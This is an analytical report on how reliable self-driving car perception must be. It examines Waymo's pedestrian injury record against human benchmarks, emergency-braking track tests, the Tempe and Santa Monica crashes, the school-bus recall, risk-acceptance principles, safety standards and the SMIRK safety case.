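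The grid does not depend on a neural network recognising the object, so the monitor can catch an unusual vehicle that the main system was never trained to detect. But the monitor offers little protection if the vehicle reflects too little laser light and the main system relies on the same lidar. The monitor's recall, the share of errors it catches, therefore has to be measured on objects that the main system misses. If a monitor detects 99% of all vehicles but only 90% of those the main system misses, it leaves 10% of the misses uncorrected.

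Buerkle and colleagues measure the monitor's false alarms by its precision, the share of its alarms that point to a real error. They report high precision and recall in CARLA tests with deliberately added errors, but precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a monitor catches every real error and raises one false alarm every 10 hours. Its precision is 91% if testers add 1,000 errors to 1,000 hours of driving, but 1% if the main system makes only one error in that time.

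The number of false alarms per hour is more useful because it does not depend on how many errors the testers add. Buerkle and colleagues treat false alarms as a loss of comfort and availability, but false alarms could also cause rear-end collisions. At one false alarm every 10 hours, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision per alarm would mean one collision per 100,000 hours on average. These collisions have to be weighed against the ones the monitor prevents.

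## What do road records and track tests show?

Driverless fleets have driven far enough for analysts to count injuries on the road instead of estimating them from detection errors. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

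### Injuries per mile

Waymo's published safety data include seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance in the same areas. The table adds three broader comparisons, with counts calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the estimate for human drivers.

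| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo's cars therefore had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, with an interval from one per 19 million to one per 96 million. The figure has changed little as the fleet has grown. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covered the first 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's summary of it gives a 92% reduction. The two results are not independent, since the later one includes the earlier miles and uses the same method.

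The data do not yet support separate conclusions about deaths and serious injuries. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes and does not report them as a separate category. An independent study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in that study were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so an average human driver would have about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over 50 million miles. At the same rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so a separate count of Waymo's fatal crashes would now be more informative.

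### Which human drivers?

The 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes depends on the human benchmark as much as on Waymo's seven crashes. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes on the same types of road in the same counties. It then adds injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, an estimated 32% of the total, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the unreported crashes, the expected number of pedestrian injury crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and the reduction falls to 89%.

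Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They left out incidents on private property, incidents with a human driving and events that were not really crashes. Of the remaining 736, only 22% were definitely or possibly serious enough to report to the police. The researchers then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas.

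| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, which supports Waymo's general claim. But the pedestrian result comes from a single crash, and its interval includes a 97% reduction and a 69% increase. The cyclist result is just as uncertain, although Waymo's own, larger dataset shows 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes than its benchmark.

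The two human benchmarks for pedestrians differ by a factor of four. Waymo's implies one pedestrian injury crash per 2.9 million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' police data contain one pedestrian crash per 11.9 million. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Location probably also contributes, because the IIHS study covers whole urban areas, while Waymo concentrates on dense districts with more people on foot. If the lower rate applied to all 271 million miles, human drivers would have had 23 pedestrian crashes, and Waymo's seven would be a reduction of 69%, with an interval of 37% to 88%. The reduction is clear even though this comparison probably understates it.

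Empty cars are another source of bias. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of several companies' driverless cars with similarly severe crashes of human-driven cars, and found that 28% of the driverless crashes caused an injury, against 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap. This bias matters much less for pedestrians, who are at risk whether or not the car is occupied.

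Teoh and colleagues add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a car safe, because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, covers cities with little snow, and cannot adjust for the time of day because human mileage data are annual averages. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also combines miles from many software versions. Waymo argues that separating them would leave too few miles per version for a reliable comparison, but the combined crash rate may not apply to the current version. Most other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

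### Emergency braking in ordinary cars

Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which brakes for a pedestrian if the driver does not. Because the same models are often sold with and without it, researchers can compare the crash rates of the two versions. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS did this in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022) and found that cars with the system had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. The reduction was about a third in daylight and on lit roads after dark, but she found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads after dark.

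Track tests show how much individual cars vary in the dark. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, a paper for the 2023 Enhanced Safety of Vehicles conference, analyses tests of eleven cars from the 2020 model year. Each car approached an adult-sized dummy with moving arms at 40 km/h on a track without street lights. The dummy crossed from the near or far side, stood still, or walked away from the car. Hsu took a collision warning as the sign that the car had detected the dummy. The totals for all eleven cars follow.

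| Light | Tests | No warning | Share without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 190 | 16 | 8% |
| Night, high beam | 191 | 32 | 17% |
| Night, low beam | 152 | 50 | 33% |

Hsu describes the high-beam results as similar to those in daylight, but the share of tests without a warning was twice as high.

The averages hide large differences between cars. Two cars gave a warning in 36 of their 37 daytime tests and in none of their 22 low-beam tests. Three others missed only one warning in 169 tests across all conditions. One car never warned of a crossing pedestrian in 19 tests, even by day, although it usually warned of a pedestrian standing or walking ahead of it.

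A warning can also come too late. Hsu reports the average time to collision when each car gave its warning. For a dummy crossing from the near side, the average across cars that gave a warning was 1.26 seconds by day and 0.86 seconds with low beams. One car's low-beam average was 0.18 seconds, which put it only 2 metres from the dummy. Stopping from 40 km/h takes nearly 8 metres even with hard braking, so this detection would count as a success in the table but could not have prevented a collision. Times to collision were longer for pedestrians who were not crossing, which suggests that the cars detected them earlier, although Hsu concludes that detection took longer.

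Track tests can reveal a serious weakness but cannot establish a low failure probability. The best car passed all 55 of its tests, but even for the conditions on the track, this shows only that its failure probability was below about 1 in 19, with 95% confidence. The tests used only adult dummies in unobstructed positions and took place in good weather.

A pedestrian's clothing also affects whether some cars brake. In track tests that IIHS published in 2025, three 2023 car models approached a dummy crossing the road in the dark at 25 mph. Two hit it in 84% and 88% of their runs, while the third hit it once. Reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing made the two worse cars less likely to brake, so clothing that helps human drivers see pedestrians may make them harder for some of these systems to detect.

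### The death in Tempe

A car can also detect a pedestrian in good time and still fail to recognise the danger. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, published a report on the crash in 2019 that reconstructed what the software had perceived.

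| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

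The car first detected Herzberg from about 110 metres away, several times the distance it needed to stop. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A test that only checked whether the system had reported an object in the right place could have counted most of these frames as correct.

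The unstable classification used up more than four seconds, but it would not have caused the death without other failures. When the software detected the danger, it waited for one second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. Braking at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the danger would not have prevented the collision, but by a rough calculation it would have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 mph. The software was designed to brake hard after the delay only if doing so would avoid the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gently.

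Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The operator was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors. A crash database would record this as one death, although changes to perception, the planner, the backup system or the operator's behaviour might each have prevented it.

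### The child in Santa Monica

More recently, a driverless Waymo car hit a child whom parked or queuing cars had hidden from view. The crash happened on 23 January 2026 near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, as other children were arriving. NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation, says the child ran across the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Land Line, the NTSB's preliminary account is that she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The Waymo was travelling at less than 6 mph when it hit her, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). The NTSB says she reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

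After the impact, the car "continued braking" and stopped almost immediately, according to an NTSB passage that Santa Monica Lookout quotes. The car had therefore begun to brake before it hit her, and perception probably did not miss her entirely. Perception may have detected her as soon as she was visible, or a few tenths of a second late. The planner may also have chosen too high a speed for a street with children and double-parked cars, where even a perfect detector cannot see someone behind an SUV. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Whichever explanation is correct, the crash should be one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes under Waymo's definitions.

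### A low crash rate and a repeated failure

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. American drivers must normally stop for these buses because children may cross the road. An NHTSA official, Topka, wrote to Waymo about a letter from Austin's school district that listed 19 such incidents. Schools in Atlanta reported six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

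In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerns prediction and planning. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September had changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with this behaviour but no collisions, and said that the sensors could still detect people while a car was passing a bus. It had updated all the vehicles by 17 November.

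NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

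In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, St-Pierre reports.

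Nobody has established that this is a perception failure. Waymo attributes the original defect to the software's reasoning about a bus it had already stopped for. In the January incident, the remote assistant made the immediate error. The car may have sent its question because its perception system produced an uncertain reading of the lights, or as a routine check before passing a bus. The regulator opened its query to determine the causes of the later incidents.

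Whatever the cause, a fleet can have this problem and still have a very low crash rate, because encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny share of driving and most illegal passes harm nobody. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries when it announced the recall. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 illegal passes would injure a child (an invented figure). The 25 incidents in Austin and Atlanta would then have a 97.5% chance of causing no injuries. Even if one of them had injured a child, Waymo's total would have risen only from seven pedestrian injury crashes to eight, and its reduction in such crashes would still have been about 91%.

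### Perception, planning or luck

A crash rate depends on the whole car and the traffic around it, so it cannot by itself show how good the perception system is. A fleet with worse detectors could have the same low rate as one whose detectors rarely miss anyone, because its cars drive slowly, leave large gaps and stop when uncertain, or because pedestrians jump out of the way. Chance also matters when there are only seven crashes, since a fleet with a true average of 12 would have seven or fewer about 9% of the time.

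The record sets an upper limit on the rate of harmful perception failures that injured pedestrians, because there cannot have been more of these failures than pedestrian injury crashes. If the seven crashes are a complete count, the failures occurred at an average rate of at most about one per 19 million miles, the upper end of the interval for all pedestrian injury crashes. Converting this rate into a probability per encounter would also require knowing how many pedestrians the cars had to respond to, which cannot be determined from mileage.

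Rear-end crashes give further evidence about perception, because a car that fails to detect a vehicle ahead is likely to run into the back of it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers, although the estimate comes from only two crashes. Jang found a similar pattern across several operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers. Both results suggest that these cars rarely overlook a vehicle directly ahead, but they provide little evidence about pedestrians.

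False alarms should appear as crashes in which another driver rear-ends a robotaxi that braked for no reason. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and show a smaller reduction (48%) than most other types. Unnecessary braking could partly explain this, but so could inattentive drivers behind cars that braked correctly. Teoh and colleagues estimate that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more. False alarms have therefore not made these crashes clearly more common than they are for human drivers, but they may still cause some of them.

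The crash reports do not settle the question, because the companies write the descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with the separately recorded points of contact. The contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text, even though Jang had instructed it to consider only the geometry of the collision. The reports also lack a second-by-second record like the one investigators had in Tempe. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a car that hit a pedestrian saw the person too late, misjudged their movement or had no chance to stop.

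## How low must the probability be?

Seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles is a low rate compared with that of human drivers, but whether it is low enough depends on the target. Developers usually start with a target for the whole vehicle, based on human crash rates, and divide it among the components, including perception.

### Starting from human drivers

On German motorways, human drivers have a severe accident roughly once in 100,000 hours. A car ten times as safe would have one per million hours. If 19.9% of severe misses lead to a collision, as in Oboril and colleagues' motorway model, that target allows one severe miss per 200,000 hours. A car a hundred times as safe as human drivers could have only one severe miss per 2 million hours.

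People disagree about how much safer than human drivers a self-driving car should be. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites two answers. Peng Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that people might tolerate a car four to five times as safe, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 that a 10% improvement is enough to justify deployment.

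The choice of which human drivers to compare against matters about as much as the choice of factor. Koopman and Widen give rates of one death per 74 million miles in the US and one per 192 million in the UK, so a car that only matched American drivers would have 2.6 times the death rate of British drivers. Within Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. If a car drove only on the Turnpike and had a fifth of the death rate of the most dangerous roads, it would be no safer than the human drivers there.

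The age of the human drivers' cars also affects the comparison. Suppose (the figures are invented) that over the same distance, ordinary cars have 100 crashes and new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 when people drive them. If the new cars have 90 when a computer drives them, the developer can truthfully report 10% fewer crashes than average, even though people crash less often in the same cars. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite Noah Goodall's analysis of a driver-supervised automation feature, which estimated that early users had 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, after adjustment. The manufacturer could still report far fewer crashes than the average American car.

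### Principles for accepting a risk

Other industries have had to decide how much risk to accept from a new technology, and the principles they used lead to different targets. Dong and colleagues describe the first three principles in the table, and Koopman and Widen describe the fourth.

| Principle | Where it comes from | Condition for accepting the risk |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | UK law | Reducing the risk further would take unreasonable cost or effort |
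| Globally at least equivalent (GALE) | French railway law | The new system is at least as safe as comparable existing ones |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | European railways | The new system adds little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die naturally |
| Positive risk balance | German government ethics commission, 2017 | The new system causes less harm than human drivers |

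Under ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), the acceptable risk depends on the cost of reducing it further, so it falls as sensors become cheaper. If an extra sensor costs €500 per car and would prevent one death per 10,000 cars, it costs €5 million per death prevented. The developer has to fit it unless that cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, even if the car is already safer than human drivers.

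Under the minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) principle, as used in European railway practice, a new system may add at most one death a year per 100,000 people, a twentieth of the natural death rate in the safest age group. At the American rate of one death per 74 million miles, 100,000 people who each drive 10,000 miles a year would be involved in about 14 deaths. A self-driving car that only matched American drivers would therefore fail this test.

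The result under GALE depends on what counts as a comparable system. A robotaxi might replace a private car, a bus or a train. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen point out that public transport is far safer than driving, so robotaxis that attract its passengers could increase deaths even if they are as safe as other cars.

Positive risk balance is the principle most often used for cars, particularly by German manufacturers. Dong and colleagues also consider average human performance a promising starting point for many systems that use machine learning.

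### Dividing the target among components

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that can cause it. An OR gate means any one of several failures is enough, so their rates add if the failures are rare. An AND gate means several things must go wrong together, so their probabilities multiply. Engineers can work up the tree to calculate the accident rate, or down it to find how often each component can be allowed to fail.

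Suppose the target is one severe accident per million hours on motorways. The developer might divide it as follows (all figures are invented).

| Cause of a severe accident | Accidents allowed per 10 million hours |
|---|---|
| Perception misses or misplaces a road user | 3 |
| Perception raises a false alarm | 1 |
| Prediction or planning error | 3 |
| Fault in the brakes, steering or computers | 1 |
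| Causes nobody has listed | 2 |
| Total | 10 |

An OR gate joins these five causes. Below the first is an AND gate, because a serious miss causes an accident only if the situation is dangerous and a separate emergency-braking system also fails to respond. If 20% of misses occur in dangerous situations and the backup fails in 10% of those, the main system may have

3 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 150

serious misses per 10 million hours, or one per 67,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 200,000 hours without a serious miss, compared with 10 million hours to show directly that misses cause no more than three accidents per 10 million hours.

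As with perception monitors, the 10% must apply to objects that the main system misses. If the two systems share a camera and the backup fails on half of these objects, the main system must have no more than one serious miss per 333,000 hours. The tree therefore makes testing easier only if the developer has evidence for each of its probabilities.

If encounters occur once every ten hours, as in the motorway example at the start of this report, the limit for misses is 3 harmful failures per million encounters. Another developer with the same vehicle target could choose a different limit by giving perception a larger share and planning a smaller one. Dong and colleagues expect developers to try several divisions, and to retrain or replace components, before finding a practical division.

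### What the standards and laws require

None of the main standards and laws sets a maximum failure probability for perception alone. Most let the developer set its own numerical targets but require it to argue that the whole vehicle is safe enough.

The numerical targets in ISO 26262 apply to random hardware faults. At the strictest level, the target is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Missing a pedestrian does not count as such a fault if the detector's hardware and software work as designed. For safety in general, the standard requires the absence of "unreasonable risk", meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the context.

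ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or sensors are not good enough. The developer chooses an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, and then a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to show that the system meets the criterion. For example, a criterion of one dangerous event per million hours could lead to a validation target of 3 million hours without such an event. The standard does not prescribe either figure. Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers derive requirements for AI components from the vehicle's safety requirements. It does not set a universal failure rate either.

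UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The people who write the safety case define what "safe" means, as Koopman and Widen note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. UL 4600 also strongly recommends adding up the risks of all hazards, while ISO 26262 does not explicitly require this. The total matters because a car with 50 hazards, each causing one death per billion hours, would cause one death per 20 million hours overall.

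In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues propose that future standards include a minimum score for pedestrian detection. They would test detectors at 10–20 metres and 30–50 metres, based on stopping distances at 30 and 50 km/h, and give missed pedestrians more weight than false alarms. A minimum score would be easy to check, but it is not a failure probability. In one example, they treat a detector's average precision of 90.2% as its chance of detecting a person in each frame, and calculate a 97.3% chance of detecting the person in at least two of three frames. The calculation assumes that misses are independent between frames, so it would not hold for a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame.

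The EU comes closest to setting a number for the whole vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, American drivers have about one death per 2.5 million hours and British drivers one per 6.4 million, so the EU figure is about four times as strict as the American average and one and a half times as strict as the British one. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about eight years without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the EU criterion.

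On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. They require manufacturers to have a safety management system and show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that one of the drafts relies on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum the drafts depended less on pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

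In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and regulators do not approve vehicles before release. The standards consist of tests of specific features, and many test procedures are written for cars with a driver's seat and a steering wheel. NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. In the same paper, Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA looks for patterns of incidents and has not historically considered whether the vehicle is safer than human drivers overall. Waymo's school-bus recall fits this approach, since it concerned one repeated behaviour in a fleet with a low injury rate.

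The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, but the Act does not express it as a crash rate.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their full safety cases, so outsiders usually can't see which limits they set for perception. One complete public safety case covers SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the safety case, code and data as a demonstration in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and warned that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle.

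SMIRK's operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, an image detector, YOLOv5, checks whether it is a pedestrian. A second neural network then rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. If the object passes both checks and a final plausibility check, the car brakes.

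The table gives four of the six requirements for perception and the results on the final test images. Engineers who had not helped develop the detector ran these tests.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
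| False positives per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also met the other two requirements. Its largest position error was 13 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and it easily processed the required ten images a second.

Neither version of SMIRK meets all the written requirements. The detector alone has too many false positives, and adding the filter causes too many sequences with more than one miss. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter met every requirement, but they tested the last row against a limit of 3%, while the written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences.

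The filter also affected one pedestrian far more than the others. The final test used three simulated pedestrians: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. Adding the filter raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed the road worker from 54 to 2,600, which accounts for 92% of the additional misses. For the woman, the number rose from 74 to 87, and for the child from 4,126 to 4,329, mostly beyond 80 metres. The detector's and filter's training data included no road workers, so the filter probably rejected his clothing as unfamiliar. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of images, above the 7% limit, even though the average for all three pedestrians is well below it.

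Borg and colleagues adapted most of the limits from an earlier system that detected pedestrians at crossings, and took the 93% from an example in AMLAS, a guide to safety cases for machine learning. They then checked that the limits worked in the simulator. They did not derive any of the limits from an acceptable crash rate. Their hazard analysis helps explain why the limit for false positives is so much stricter than the one for misses. A driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but has almost no chance to counteract sudden unnecessary braking. A driverless car has no driver to brake after a miss, so its developer could not simply copy these limits.

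In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and in none of the 13 with other objects. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had hardly slowed down when it hit them. The tests were also successful when the group repeated them with small random changes. Even if the tests were random samples of real encounters, braking in all 50 pedestrian tests would only show, with 95% confidence, that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 1 in 17 pedestrian encounters.

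### Is a better average enough?

Koopman and Widen agree that an automated car should cause less harm than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough. One objection is that average harm can fall while risk shifts onto vulnerable people. They quote Goodall's example of cars that kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which saves 900 lives but may still be unacceptable. They list road workers among the groups who could face a higher risk, and SMIRK shows how this could happen unintentionally. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommends that automated vehicles not increase the risk for any category of road user.

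Another objection concerns negligent driving. In court, 40 years of careful driving do not excuse a human driver who runs a red light and kills someone. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for a computer driver, with the manufacturer responsible, even if its cars halve the overall death rate. They also want developers to count crashes where someone else is legally at fault, such as rear-end crashes after unnecessary braking.

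They also object to repeated harm that a developer could prevent at reasonable cost. In one of their hypothetical examples, automated cars halve the number of deaths, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept leaving that fault in place, even though fewer people die overall.

The main reply is that more people die when a safer car is delayed. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars that are 10% safer could take over a quarter of the driving. They would prevent 250 deaths a year, so waiting five years for a better version would mean 1,250 more deaths. Kalra and Groves therefore argue that safer cars should not be held back until they are perfect. On this view, requiring that no group be worse off could leave many people to die to protect a few.

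This argument is strong if the car is known to be safer, but developers rarely know that at the start. Koopman and Widen point out that measuring a death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and that one faulty software update could cause a cluster of serious crashes across a fleet. A deployment expected to save 250 lives could then increase deaths instead. The argument is stronger for a fleet like Waymo's, where there is already strong evidence of fewer injuries.

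Many of Koopman and Widen's conditions also need not delay deployment. A developer can correct a school-bus fault, or keep its cars away from school buses until then, while the rest of the fleet keeps driving. Delay is harder to avoid when the developer must prove that no group faces a higher risk, because confirming the risk for a small group, such as children, takes far more driving than confirming the average. A regulator that demanded this proof before launch could delay a safer car for years, while one that relied on the average could approve a car more dangerous to children.
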